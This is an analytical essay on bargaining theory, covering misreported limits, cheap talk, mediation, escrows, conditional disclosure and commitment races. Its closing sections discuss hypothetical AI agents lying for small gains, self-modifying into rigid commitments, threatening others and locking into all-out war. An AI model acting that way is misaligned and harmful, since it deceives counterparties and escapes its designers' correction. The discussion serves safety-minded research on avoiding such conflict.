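| **Ana declares 60** | 20, 5 | 0, 0 |

This is another game of Chicken, in which each gains by overstating only if the other is honest.

If Ben knew that Ana would honestly declare 45, he could declare 55 and keep the whole gain of 25 units. Armstrong extends this in *Lying in negotiations* to every fairness criterion that depends on the preferences the parties report. If Ben knows Ana's preferences and she reports them honestly, he can get any outcome that the criterion would select for her and some imaginable partner by reporting that partner's preferences. Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky criteria, he can get any outcome that both prefer to no deal.

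Ana and Ben therefore can't solve the problem by agreeing on a fairness criterion. With these outside offers, each can gain at most 25 units and every unit that one gives up goes to the other, so the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian criteria all divide the gain evenly. They have no normative disagreement, but Ben's lie still works because it changes the information to which they apply the criterion.

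Armstrong suspects that the only rules that never reward lying are variants of a lottery in which the winner decides everything. A party has no reason to misstate its preferences under such a rule, because they matter only if it wins. But the winner has no reason to give up something it barely values, even if the other side badly wants it, so the parties miss most of the gains from trade.

Ben has less scope to lie if he doesn't know Ana's limit. Suppose he thinks she is equally likely to declare any minimum between 40 and 80:

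| Ben declares | Chance of a deal | Ben's average gain from a deal | Ben's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (true) | 75% | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| 40 | 50% | 15 | 7.5 |
| 45 | 37.5% | 18.75 | 7.0 |
| 50 | 25% | 22.5 | 5.6 |

He does best to declare 40, overstating by 10 units rather than 25, but he still loses a third of the deals he could have made by being honest. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that such losses are unavoidable in a broad class of bargaining problems with private limits. Without outside money, no procedure can both make honesty the best strategy and complete every worthwhile deal.

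An outside sponsor could pay for honesty by giving each side a bonus equal to half the overlap between the declared minimums. If Ben declares 30, he gets 42.5 units plus a bonus of 12.5. If he declares 45, he gets 50 plus 5. Either way he gets 55, so he gains nothing by overstating and risks losing the deal. But the sponsor pays 25 in total, as much as the deal is worth to the parties. People may also ignore the incentive. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, tested a settlement bonus in a game of simultaneous offers. Participants kept shading their offers even when the bonus was large enough to make honesty the best choice whatever the other side did.

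### What talk can still convey

Ana and Ben could talk before they declare their minimums. If Ben says "my limit is 45", Ana has no reason to believe him, since he would like her to believe it whatever his limit is. A vaguer message can be more credible. *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studied two parties with private information who can talk before they bargain. According to *Information revelation and coordination using cheap talk* (Ganguly and Ray, 2023), the 1989 paper showed that talk creates equilibria that could not exist without it. This can happen because some parties care more about getting good terms and others care more about keeping the negotiation alive.

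A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose each side's limit is either 20 or 45, with equal probability, and each says "keen" or "not keen" before the two declare binding minimums. If both say "keen", they settle on 50 each. If only one does, that side gets 40 and the other gets 60. If neither does, both declare minimums so high that no deal is possible. Each side's expected gain over its outside offer is then:

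| True limit | Says "keen" | Says "not keen" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 20 |
| 45 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

A party with a limit of 20 has a lot to lose if the talks fail, so it admits it is keen to make a deal. A party with a limit of 45 has little to lose, so it holds out for 60. Both kinds of party tell the truth, but two parties with limits of 45 miss a deal that would have given them 10 units to share.

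The parties are honest only because two claims of "not keen" end the negotiation. If they could then resume talks and settle on 50 each, a party with a limit of 20 would expect to gain 35 by saying "not keen" and only 25 by saying "keen". It would therefore lie, and the messages would no longer convey anything.

In *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, Heller and Kuzmics (2021) worked out what parties can convey by talking when they can always talk again. In their model, two players each choose one of two options and get nothing unless their choices match. Each player has a number *u* between 0 and 1 that only that player knows, and gets *u* if both choose the first option and 1 − *u* if both choose the second. A player with a *u* of 0.9 strongly prefers the first option, while one with a *u* of 0.55 only slightly prefers it.

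Heller and Kuzmics call an equilibrium communication-proof if, after any exchange of messages, another round of talk could not move the players to an equilibrium that some would prefer and none would like less, given what those messages revealed. They proved that an equilibrium is communication-proof if and only if the players never mismatch, always choose the option they both prefer when there is one, and send messages that reveal only which option each prefers, not how strongly.

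If players always end up choosing the same option as each other, they can't credibly reveal how much they care, because a message can only make one option more likely and the other less likely. Everyone who prefers an option, even slightly, will send whichever message makes it most likely. When the players prefer different options, they need a convention, such as always choosing the first of the two options or tossing a coin. These conventions work whatever the players believe about how common each preference is, so two designers could use the same one even if they have different guesses about which agents their own will meet.

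The players lose something by not revealing how much they care. In one example, four values of *u* are equally common: about 0.1, just below 0.5, just above 0.5 and about 0.9. Players who reveal only which option they prefer average 0.6. They would average about 0.65 if they could see each other's values and always chose the option with the larger total. But if they had to report those values themselves, everyone would exaggerate.

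Heller and Kuzmics found an equilibrium between the two, with a payoff of about 0.627. Players say how strongly they feel, and the one with the stronger preference gets their way. When two players with strong and opposite preferences meet, they sometimes choose independently, and then they usually mismatch. That happens to only about 4 per cent of pairs, but the risk stops players with mild preferences from claiming strong ones. But this equilibrium is not communication-proof, because two players about to choose independently would both rather keep talking and toss a coin.

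The result assumes that every player prefers any match to a mismatch. It would apply to Ana and Ben if they were choosing between two criteria and would both accept either one. It does not cover cases where one option might be worse than an outside offer. If even a few players would insist on one option whatever the other player did, only one of the conventions survives, and which one depends on how common such players are.

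### What people reveal when lying would pay

People are often more honest than these models assume. In an experiment by Kathleen Valley and colleagues, bargainers could talk before making offers. Farrell and Rabin noted that these bargainers did better than Myerson and Satterthwaite's theoretical maximum, and took this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when they have a reason to lie.

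*Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a version of the contract game with private payoffs. Each player got 1 from a match on their own favourite and either 0.65 or 0.9 from a match on the other's. Only that player knew which, and the chance of 0.9 was 40 per cent. The 144 students were divided equally between three conditions, in which both players, one player or neither could say before choosing, truthfully or not, whether their lower payoff was 0.65 or 0.9. They played 20 rounds with randomly changing partners.

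| Who could state a value | True statements | Predicted average payoff | Pairs that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 0.456 | 52% |
| Both | 78% | 0.67 | 63% |
| One | 81% | 0.905 | 69% |

When both players speak, honesty is possible in theory. If their values differ, the player with 0.9 gives way, because that player loses less by doing so. If their values are the same, they have no basis for deciding who should give way, so they choose at random and mismatch about half the time. The risk of a mismatch again discourages lying, but only if high values are neither too common nor too rare. With these payoffs, Ganguly and Ray's formula requires the chance that a player's value is 0.9 to be between about 33 and 40 per cent, and the experiment used a figure at the top of that range. Two-way talk may therefore work less well in other settings.

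Ganguly and Ray show that when only one player speaks, honest statements can't guide what self-interested players do. A speaker whose value is 0.9 should claim 0.65 so that the other player gives way. Yet 79 per cent of speakers with that value admitted it, and after they did, 77 per cent of pairs matched on the listener's favourite. Players earned the most with one-way talk because a single honest statement always settled who should give way, although the advantage over two-way talk was statistically weak until the later rounds.

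Cabrales and colleagues suggest that people dislike lying and that honesty felt fair over 20 rounds because nobody was always on the losing side. Honesty also cost little, since a speaker who admitted to 0.9 gave up only 0.1 points, or ten pence, per round. Designers may not be able to expect the same honesty from software. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, suggest that standard game theory may describe advanced computer agents better than it describes people, in which case an agent would lie to gain the ten pence.

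The players in this experiment needed a way to choose the same option much more than they needed to know each other's values. If each pair had tossed a shared coin to choose an option, the players would have averaged 0.875 points per round without revealing anything. Perfectly honest one-way talk would have added only 0.03. The players actually earned about £11 each over 20 rounds, or 0.55 points per round.

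### What each side has to trust

A coin toss doesn't help when a deal might be worse than someone's outside offer. Ana and Ben then need to find out whether their limits are compatible without either giving the other a number to exploit. They could use a mediator, an escrow or disclosure that depends on what the other side has committed to do.

| Remedy | Who learns a party's limit | What the party must trust |
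|---|---|---|
| Mediator | The mediator, who passes on only a recommendation | The mediator keeps its message secret and follows the announced plan, even when that means refusing to help |
| Escrow | The escrow agent, and the other side only if there is a deal | The agent keeps the numbers secret and calculates the midpoint correctly |
| Conditional disclosure | The other side, if it has made the required commitment | The other side's evidence is genuine and its commitment will hold |

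### A mediator who hears each side privately

A mediator can help even without money, power or special knowledge. This idea comes from Myerson. Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani later built a model of it. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested that model with 144 participants in 12 sessions.

Pairs of players had to divide 100 points. Each was privately either strong or weak. If they failed to agree, they fought, and only 70 points were left. Two players of the same type then got 35 each, but a strong player took all 70 from a weak one. In the direct-talk condition, the players told each other "strong" or "weak", or stayed silent, and then made demands. In the mediation condition, they sent these messages privately to a computer. When strong and weak players were equally common, the computer followed this plan, which the participants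 could see:

| What the players report | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends 50 each |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 70 for the strong player and 30 for the weak one five times in eight, and otherwise 50 each |
| Both strong | Recommends 50 each half the time, and otherwise refuses to mediate, so they fight |

Because of the refusals, weak players gain nothing by lying. If everyone else is honest and accepts the recommendations, a weak player expects 43.75 points from telling the truth and the same from claiming to be strong. A weak player who lies gets more from a weak opponent but risks a fight with a strong one.

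The computer also has to hide information from strong players. A strong player who receives a recommendation of 50 can't tell whether the opponent is strong or weak. Under the plan, the chance that the opponent is strong is 4/7, so the player's expected payoff from fighting is 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50. That equals the recommendation, so the player has no reason to refuse it. If the player knew that the opponent was weak, fighting would yield 70. Two people talking directly can't create this uncertainty while telling each other the truth.

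In theory, 87.5 per cent of pairs should have reached a peaceful deal through the computer. In a second version, in which only a third of players were strong, the figure was 77.8 per cent. The results were:

| | Weak players who told the truth | Pairs that reached a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Half strong, direct talk | 31% | 57% |
| Half strong, computer mediator | 57% | 55% |
| A third strong, direct talk | 30% | 49% |
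| A third strong, computer mediator | 64% | 46% |

Private messages made weak players much more honest but did not lead to more deals. When half the players were strong, the main reasons were that many weak players still claimed to be strong and that honest strong players rejected more than a third of the recommendations of 50. The false claims made the computer refuse to mediate more often than it would have if everyone had been honest.

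Those rejections show that the plan is fragile, because it leaves an honest strong player exactly indifferent between 50 points and a fight. If even a few weak players lie, or a few strong players are likely to refuse, fighting becomes the better choice. Casella and colleagues calculated that a simpler plan that does not hide the opponent's report would in theory bring peace in 80 per cent of cases, and would still work with a small amount of lying. A designer who expects imperfect partners may do better with the simpler plan.

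The mediator also has to be willing to let a deal fail. When participants acted as the mediator, without an announced plan, pairs reached a deal only 50 per cent of the time if half the players were strong and 40 per cent if a third were.

Mediation may have even less to offer Ana and Ben. Casella and colleagues cite a result by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay for a very similar model, in which a mediator can't improve on direct talk if the private information, such as a party's own cost of fighting, matters only to the party that holds it. In the experiment, one player's strength affected what the other would get from a fight, but Ben's outside offer doesn't change what Ana would get without a deal.

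### An escrow for sealed limits

An escrow requires less of the third party. In *Settlement Escrows*, Gertner and Miller (1994) designed one for lawsuits. The plaintiff and the defendant each send a settlement figure to a neutral agent, such as a court clerk. If the defendant offers at least as much as the plaintiff demands, the case settles at the midpoint. Otherwise the agent reveals nothing, not even whether anyone made an offer.

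Secrecy matters because an open offer can hurt the person who makes it. If a plaintiff openly offers to settle for little, the defendant concludes that the case is weak and offers even less. In an escrow, the defendant learns of the low demand only if the two figures cross, and by then the case has settled.

Ana and Ben could submit their minimums to an escrow. If Ana submits 45 and Ben 30, they have a deal and Ana gets 57.5. If they don't reach a deal, what Ana learns depends on how reasonable her own figure was. If she submitted 45, she knows that Ben did not submit 55 or less. If she submitted 95, she learns almost nothing, so she can't use an absurd figure to find out Ben's limit. But a party that refuses to submit a reasonable figure can still gain by appearing tougher than it is. Gertner and Miller accept that the escrow reduces this problem without removing it.

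The escrow does not stop people from overstating their limits, because it uses the same midpoint rule that rewarded Ben for declaring 45. It does protect an honest party from having its number used against it in later talks. Gertner and Miller intended it to supplement ordinary bargaining, so the parties can keep negotiating if the escrow fails, which makes it less risky to submit an inflated figure. If Ana and Ben do make a deal, Ana can work out from her 57.5 that Ben submitted 30. That does him no harm this time, but it could if they bargain again while he has the same outside offer.

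In *Settlement escrows*, Babcock and Landeo (2004) tested a bargaining game based on Gertner and Miller's model. When one side had information that the other lacked, adding an escrow significantly raised the share of disputes that settled. This is a better result than Casella and colleagues found for mediation, but the two games differ too much to compare directly. An escrow is also easier to use, since nobody has to guess what a recommendation implies about the other side.

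Gertner and Miller expected escrows to help most when one side's information changes what the dispute is worth to both, as the strength of a legal case does. They thought a worker who reveals a low alternative wage suffers less, because the disclosure doesn't change what the worker is worth to the employer. But revealing a poor alternative can still hurt. If Ana learns that Ben has only 30 units to fall back on, she can hold out for 70.

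### Disclosure that depends on the other side's commitment

Ben could also prove his limit by showing Ana the other supplier's written offer. This differs from cheap talk because he can withhold the document but can't fake it.

In many situations, being able to prove private information is enough to make people disclose it. Suppose Ben's outside offer could be 10, 20 or 30 units, and Ana treats him better if she thinks it is larger. If it is 30, he shows it. Ana then takes silence to mean 10 or 20, so if it is 20, he shows that too, to avoid being mistaken for someone with 10. Ana can then infer from silence that his offer is 10. Economists call this unraveling.

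The process can stop if proof takes much money or effort to provide, if Ana isn't sure that Ben has any proof to show, or if the proof would also reveal something else. Di Giovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries close to war. One country could avoid the war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the other country could attack, so it refuses the inspection and the two countries fight.

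Di Giovanni and Clifton propose that each side make its disclosure conditional. Each submits a program that can examine the other's program before revealing anything. In the war example, the strong country's program would open the army to inspection only if the other side's program committed that side to a peaceful split and to not exploiting the weak point.

They proved that such programs can support any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each party at least as much as it could expect if the others worked together to punish it. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit does not apply because it comes from the need to make honest reports attractive, and here the parties prove their information instead of reporting it. A party that departs from the plan gets no information and faces punishment.

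The hard part is avoiding a circle in which each program waits for the other to decide. In the proof, a program discloses only if its partner uses exactly the program the plan assigns to that partner. Independently designed agents would rarely meet that condition, even if their behavior were compatible. Di Giovanni and Clifton therefore also built a version that responds to what the other program would do rather than to its exact code.

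In 2023, when they published this work, they considered such abilities out of reach of existing systems and presented the result as an upper bound on what agents could achieve. Even if two agents could read each other's code, they could not use it to verify facts that lie outside it. Ana's program could show Ben that it is instructed to refuse anything below 45, but that would not prove that her other supplier's offer exists, and her designers could have chosen the instruction to mislead him.

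With conditional disclosure, the parties must also choose among the many outcomes it can support. Ana's program might reveal her limit only to a partner committed to giving her 60 units, and Ben's only to a partner committed to giving him 45. Both limits would then stay secret, and the parties would lose the 25 units of possible gain.

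## Timing: when an announcement becomes a first-mover commitment

An announcement can influence the other side because it gives them information, or because the person making it can no longer take it back. In Ana and Ben's original problem, neither has an outside offer and both know that Ben can use at most 60 of the 100 units. If Ana says that she follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion, Ben learns why she wants 62.5 units. If her announcement also makes it painful for her to accept less, he has a reason to settle for 37.5 even if he thinks the criterion is wrong.

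### How a stated principle comes to bind its author

Schelling thought that a convincing commitment usually needs a principle behind it. A union will struggle to persuade an employer that it would strike for $2.07½ rather than settle for $2.02¼, because nothing marks the first figure as a stopping point. If the figure follows from a principle, such as profit sharing or increases in line with the cost of living, the union has a better reason to stop there. A negotiator can also put the principle itself at risk. Schelling's example is a country that has always refused to recognise governments imposed by force. If the country bases a demand on that policy, backing down would discredit the policy, so the other side may believe that the country would prefer no deal to conceding.

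Ana can therefore commit more strongly to a criterion than to the number 62.5 alone. The criterion applies to every deal she makes, so if she abandons it for Ben, later partners who hear of it will expect her to abandon it for them too. Schelling noted that this works only if others can see both the original position and the final deal. The tactic also favours a party with many other negotiations ahead of it. A company whose agent will make thousands of deals can say that an exception would hurt it in later ones, but a customer who will bargain only once can't say this.

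Retreat can hurt a bargainer for other reasons. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, lists voters who punish a leader for backing down from a public demand, employers who penalise a negotiator for conceding, and loss of face. Fixed instructions, by contrast, make retreat impossible.

| What holds a party to its statement | What this requires | How it can fail |
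|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Others see both the statement and the deal | The parties keep one of them secret |
| Voters, employers or loss of face | The other side knows that retreat would be costly | The party finds a way to retreat without seeming to |
| A penalty owed to a third party | The other side can't negotiate with the third party | The third party accepts a small payment to cancel the penalty |
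| Fixed instructions or code | The other side can inspect them and knows that nobody can change them in time | The owner can still issue new instructions |

A principle is easier to reinterpret than a number. Schelling pointed out that a negotiator can weaken an opponent's commitment by showing that a word in it, such as "productivity", is ambiguous. Ana's criterion refers to the most each side could have had, so Ben could argue that she could never have had 100 units, because he would not have agreed to a deal that gave him nothing. If she accepts the argument, she can take less without abandoning her criterion. Dutta mentions a real case from the talks between Canada and the United States over Arctic waters in the 1980s. Canada had publicly claimed sovereignty, which left its negotiators little room to compromise until a later round, when they sidestepped the issue. A criterion written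 as executable code can't be reinterpreted this way, which makes it a firmer but more dangerous commitment.

### Binding first or waiting

Suppose Ana and Ben can each bind themselves to their favoured criterion or wait. If only one does so, the other gives way. If both wait, they split the difference between the two criteria, and if both bind themselves, they get nothing (Ana's payoff first):

| | Ben binds himself to Nash | Ben waits |
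|---|---|---|
| **Ana binds herself to Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 0, 0 | 62.5, 37.5 |
| **Ana waits** | 50, 50 | 56.25, 43.75 |

The game is in equilibrium when one side binds itself and the other waits. If Ana binds herself, Ben gets 37.5 units by waiting and nothing by binding himself too. If Ben waits, Ana gets 62.5 by binding herself and only 56.25 by waiting. The same holds with the roles reversed. If both wait, the game is not in equilibrium, because either could gain 6.25 by binding first.

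In a third equilibrium, both randomise. Ana binds herself with probability 1/7 and Ben with probability 1/9, so they clash in one case out of 63, and both do slightly worse on average than if they always waited. The result is the same as when they chose between declaring narrow and wide sets of acceptable criteria, because the payoffs are the same. Here, however, one of them may be able to move before the other.

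If Ana binds herself first and Ben sees it before he acts, they don't clash, and she gets 62.5. Once she has bound herself, only Ben can prevent the loss of the deal. Schelling compared this to the "last clear chance" in accident law, which concerns the party who could still have avoided the collision when the other no longer could. When only one person can talk, that person also tends to get their way without any commitment, but can still back down if the listener refuses.

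### Late messages and overconfidence

The danger comes from the delay between making a commitment and the other side learning of it. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, where an offer binds its writer once signed. Before one letter arrives, the other person may have signed an incompatible offer, and then neither can accept the other's terms.

The chance that two agents make conflicting commitments depends on how long their messages take to arrive. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents each start at a random moment in the same hour. Each immediately commits to its favoured criterion unless it has already received the other's commitment, in which case it gives way. If messages take *d* minutes, the agents clash whenever they start less than *d* minutes apart, which has probability 1 − (1 − *d*/60)².

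| Message delay | Deals lost | Ana's average | Ben's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 56.25 | 43.75 |
| 1 minute | 3.3% | 54.4 | 42.3 |
| 3 minutes | 9.8% | 50.8 | 39.5 |
| 6 minutes | 19% | 45.6 | 35.4 |

Suppose the two designers must choose in advance between this racing rule and never binding. With a delay of three minutes, Ana's designer does better by racing whatever Ben's designer chooses. If Ben's agent races, she averages 50.8 by racing and gets 50 by never binding. If his agent never binds, she gets 62.5 by racing and 56.25 by never binding. Ben's designer is in the same position, so both race and lose almost a tenth of their deals, although each would do better if neither raced. With a delay of six minutes, an agent that expects the other to race does better by giving way, so the designers are again playing a game of Chicken.

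A fast channel reduces the losses, but each side may prefer not to use it. Schelling observed that someone who can't receive messages has an advantage if the other side knows it, because a commitment can't deter a person who never hears of it. If Ben knows that Ana's agent will commit as soon as it starts and can't receive messages, he should wait rather than commit. If both agents shut off their channels for this reason and commit at the start, their commitments will conflict every time.

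Overconfidence can cause a clash even without delay. Ana should bind herself if she thinks the chance that Ben will bind himself is below one in nine, and Ben's threshold is one in seven. If each puts the other's chance of binding at one in twenty, Ana expects 59.4 units from binding and 55.9 from waiting, while Ben expects 47.5 from binding and 43.4 from waiting. Both therefore bind themselves and get nothing. Their estimates are only a few percentage points below the thresholds, but any estimate below the threshold leads to binding. If half of the designers on each side were this confident and the rest always waited, a quarter of all pairs would clash.

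Schelling also described situations in which caution is wiser. When the worst deal a party is free to accept is much better than no deal, its main aim may be to stop the other side from making a misguided commitment. Ana is in this position. She would lose 50 units if her commitment clashed with Ben's but gain only 6.25 by committing before him.

### Announced demands with uncertain retreat

Real commitments are rarely absolute, and a party may not know how hard retreat will be until it has announced a demand. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, built the first formal model of this. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, reworked it with slightly simpler payoffs. Both sides announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each side privately learns whether it can retreat without loss or would lose more than the whole deal is worth.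 Each then either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other has offered. If both accept, each gets what the other offered plus half of what remains.

Let *q* be the chance that a party has too much to lose by retreating. Each party knows exactly how much the other values every share of the deal, but not whether the other is in that position. For any *q* between 0 and 1, Dutta found an equilibrium in which the parties make incompatible demands and lose the deal with probability *q*². If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of losing the deal, so rational parties can't avoid it.

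To see why, suppose *q* is one quarter and Ana and Ben are about to ask for 50 units each. Ana considers asking for just under 70 instead. If Ben can retreat, he will, because Ana may be unable to. If Ana can retreat, she will too, for the same reason. Her results, rounded to whole units, are:

| | Probability | Ana gets |
|---|---|---|
| Only Ben can retreat | 3/16 | 70 |
| Only Ana can retreat | 3/16 | 50 |
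| Both can retreat | 9/16 | 60 |
| Neither can retreat | 1/16 | 0 |

Her average is about 56 units, so she does better by asking for more. Ben has the same incentive, so the even split does not hold. The gain disappears when *q* reaches one half, because both would then be stuck at the same time too often.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, reached a bleaker result with a model in which negotiators can attempt to commit at a small cost. If attempts never fail, either one side or the other takes everything, or there is a high probability of conflict. If attempts can fail, both sides demand everything and lose the deal whenever both commitments hold. They lose 25 per cent of deals when each commitment holds half the time, and 81 per cent when each holds 90 per cent of the time.

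Each of these demands is a sensible reply to the other. If Ben demands everything and his commitment holds, Ana gets nothing whether or not she has committed. If his commitment fails and hers holds, she takes everything. She therefore risks only the small loss involved in making the attempt. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that the result depends on parties being able to attempt commitment only before negotiations start. Designers usually write an agent's instructions at that stage too.

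Later models change how long commitments last and how many parties must agree. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) let commitments decay at random and let uncommitted negotiators make new ones. The two sides begin with incompatible offers and wait until one commitment decays. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the final terms. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies parties who declare that they will reject anything below a threshold, where the declaration binds only with some probability. An inefficient equilibrium always exists if everyone must agree, but every equilibrium is efficient if a majority is enough.

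### When a modest demand is stronger

Ellingsen and Miettinen assumed that a party's chance of standing firm doesn't depend on what the other side demands. Dutta questioned this in 2011 with a model in which both sides learn almost exactly how much they would lose by backing down before they decide whether to do so. He gave the example of the Indian campaigner Anna Hazare, who made public demands about an anti-corruption bill that year. Nobody knew at first how the public would react, but polls and rallies soon showed that Hazare had far more to lose by backing down than the government did, and the government gave way. Dutta found that no equilibrium leads to a clash if both sides always stand to lose the same amount by backing down and that amount can take any value in a range. A party that asks for more makes it harder for the other side to concede, so each would rather have made the smaller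 demand.

His 2023 model makes retreat more expensive the further a party has to retreat. Suppose Ben demands 50 units and each side loses two units' worth of standing for every unit it concedes. The next table shows what each would have left by giving way to the other, if an impasse would end the talks and leave both with nothing:

| Ana demands | Ana has left if she gives way | Ben has left if he gives way |
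|---|---|---|
| 55 | 40 | 35 |
| 62.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 70 | 10 | −10 |
| 80 | −10 | −40 |

If Ana demands 55, Ben is willing to accept. If she demands 70, he prefers no deal, so her demand commits him to refusing. Ana is still better off backing down than having no deal, and she ends up with 10 units. If she demands 80, both prefer no deal to giving way.

In the full model, the parties can announce new demands after an impasse. Dutta found that they agree at once if they know each other well enough to avoid outcomes that both dislike. If they are equally patient, value every unit equally and can both use all 100 units, a penalty of two for each unit conceded allows any split between 40–60 and 60–40. With a penalty of ten, Ana gets between 47.6 and 52.4, and the range shrinks towards an even split as the penalty rises. If Ana always loses twice as much by retreating as Ben does, the split approaches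 two thirds for her and one third for him as the penalties rise. This limit is a version of the egalitarian criterion that gives the parties gains in a fixed ratio instead of equal gains. The ratio depends on their patience and on who would lose more by backing down, not on whose claim is fairer.

Parties who know each other less well may first make several rounds of incompatible demands. In these equilibria, they start with extreme demands and gradually soften them, much as people do in real negotiations.

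The difference between the two kinds of model matters when choosing a commitment device. An agent that stands firm because of its reputation resembles a party in Dutta's model, and its partner can make giving way easier by asking for less. An agent whose code refuses anything below 62.5 is closer to the party that Ellingsen and Miettinen describe, because no offer below that figure will change its response.

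### Commitment races between AI systems

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo applied these concerns to advanced AI in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He argued that an agent that chooses actions only for their expected consequences will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to credible threats, however unfair. It therefore gains by committing before the other side does. Such agents would collectively do better to learn more about the world and each other first, but each fears losing its advantage if it waits.

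Whether an agent commits first can depend on what it has already worked out about its opponent, not just on clock time. Once it has predicted what the opponent will do, it is already responding to that prediction. It may therefore want to commit before thinking about the opponent at all, but that is also when it knows least about which commitments are wise.

Kokotajlo's example is Ana and Ben's dispute with much higher stakes. Two artificial general intelligences think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution, and the other defines it as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war, although each wanted only to protect itself from unfair demands and chose a standard that many economists would defend.

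One objection is that people seldom get into such fights. Kokotajlo replied that people find it hard to make lasting commitments on a whim, while an AI system could make one by changing its own code. Other agents might also find its commitments more credible, and concern for its reputation might restrain it less. He was not certain the problem is serious, but he thought the stakes were high enough to justify much more work on it.

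### Accepting an unfair demand just rarely enough

The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who appears committed. If someone demands $6 out of $10 and you think $5 is fair, he proposes that you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then gets just under $5 on average, and committing earlier doesn't raise that amount.

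Suppose Ana has bound herself to demand 62.5 units and Ben thinks 50 is fair. He should accept less than 80 per cent of the time, because 80 per cent of 62.5 is 50. At that limit, the costs are:

| | Ana's average | Ben's average | Deals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana asks for 50 and Ben accepts | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| Ana demands 62.5 and Ben always accepts | 62.5 | 37.5 | 0% |
| Ana demands 62.5 and Ben accepts 80% of the time | 50 | 30 | 20% |

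Ben gives up 7.5 units on average, compared with always accepting, to make sure that Ana gains nothing from her demand. If she foresees this and cares only about her share, she asks for 50 and both avoid the loss. Ben gives up less against greedier partners. If Ana demands 95, he accepts just under 53 per cent of the time and gives up about 2.4 units, because accepting would have given him little anyway.

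The losses are harder to avoid when both sides are sincere, and a rule designed to deter exploitation then punishes people for having a different idea of fairness. Suppose a coin toss decides who makes a final offer, and each side always proposes the split it considers fair. When Ben demands 50, Ana thinks he deserves only 37.5, so she accepts at most 75 per cent of the time. Overall, they lose 22.5 per cent of their deals. Ana averages 43.75 and Ben 33.75, compared with 56.25 and 43.75 if each accepted whatever the other proposed.

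DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, calls this approach the Fair Policy and argues that it does not solve the problem. The policy deters Ana only if she chooses her demand in response to it. She may refuse to do that because she doesn't want to be exploitable, which is also why Ben refuses to adapt to her demand. If she has already committed to a demand, Ben's refusals punish her without changing it.

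The policy would work if nearly every agent used it and had the same idea of fairness, but DiGiovanni doubts that capable agents would all arrive at it. Two agents can share a theory of rational choice and still disagree about how to model the situation or what evidence matters most. They may also have learned from different partners. An agent that has mostly met stubborn partners may learn to give way, while one that has mostly met partners who give in easily may learn to demand more.

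If Ben and agents like him accept a demand for 62.5 units 79 per cent of the time, Ana gains by making that demand once about one in twenty of her partners always gives way. To deter her when up to half of her partners always give way, the others would have to cut their acceptance rate to 60 per cent. They would then average only 22.5 units whenever she held firm anyway.

DiGiovanni also considers updateless agents, which act on the plan that would have seemed best before they learned certain facts. Such an agent can avoid a foolish commitment made only because it hadn't yet thought of a better criterion. But if both agents ignore what they learn about each other's demands, they are again playing a simultaneous game of Chicken, and their expectations about each other may not match. Commitments that were reasonable given each agent's beliefs can then still lead to a result that both regret.

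He thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. Fair demands are safer than aggressive ones because more partners will accept them. But he objects that the arguments for confidence rely on overly strong assumptions about how the other side will respond.

### Partial commitments and published norms

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) sets out a broader, two-phase model of how AI agents might bargain with commitments. In the first phase, each agent can commit to some limits on how it will bargain, open or close channels through which it learns of the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. This phase ends when each agent knows which single bargaining program the other has adopted. In the second phase, the programs report their demands and what they will do if the talks fail. They then either agree or lock in incompatible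 demands.

A program can make its demands conditional. In DiGiovanni's example, a program demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually accept, and otherwise insists on at least half. Its owner can avoid both making a rigid demand and giving way to whoever commits first.

Agents also don't have to commit to everything at once. An agent might hand its later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. Or its developer might put strong norms of impartiality into a model specification, the document that describes how an AI system should behave, and let others audit it. Agents and developers can make these partial commitments early and leave the choice of a complete program until the agent knows more.

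The model gives an agent a new reason to close its channels. Suppose Ana wants to adopt a sophisticated conditional program but can't yet prove to Ben that she has adopted it. If he thinks he can influence her in the meantime, he may bind himself to a high demand. By refusing to learn about his commitments until she is ready, she removes his reason to do so. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky, because Ben may be doing the same.

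Unlike Crawford, Dutta, and Ellingsen and Miettinen, DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium or have accurate beliefs about each other. This makes the model more realistic for agents whose designers have never met, but the model can't predict how often these agents will clash. It also assumes that every commitment is fully credible and leaves out private information and reputation.

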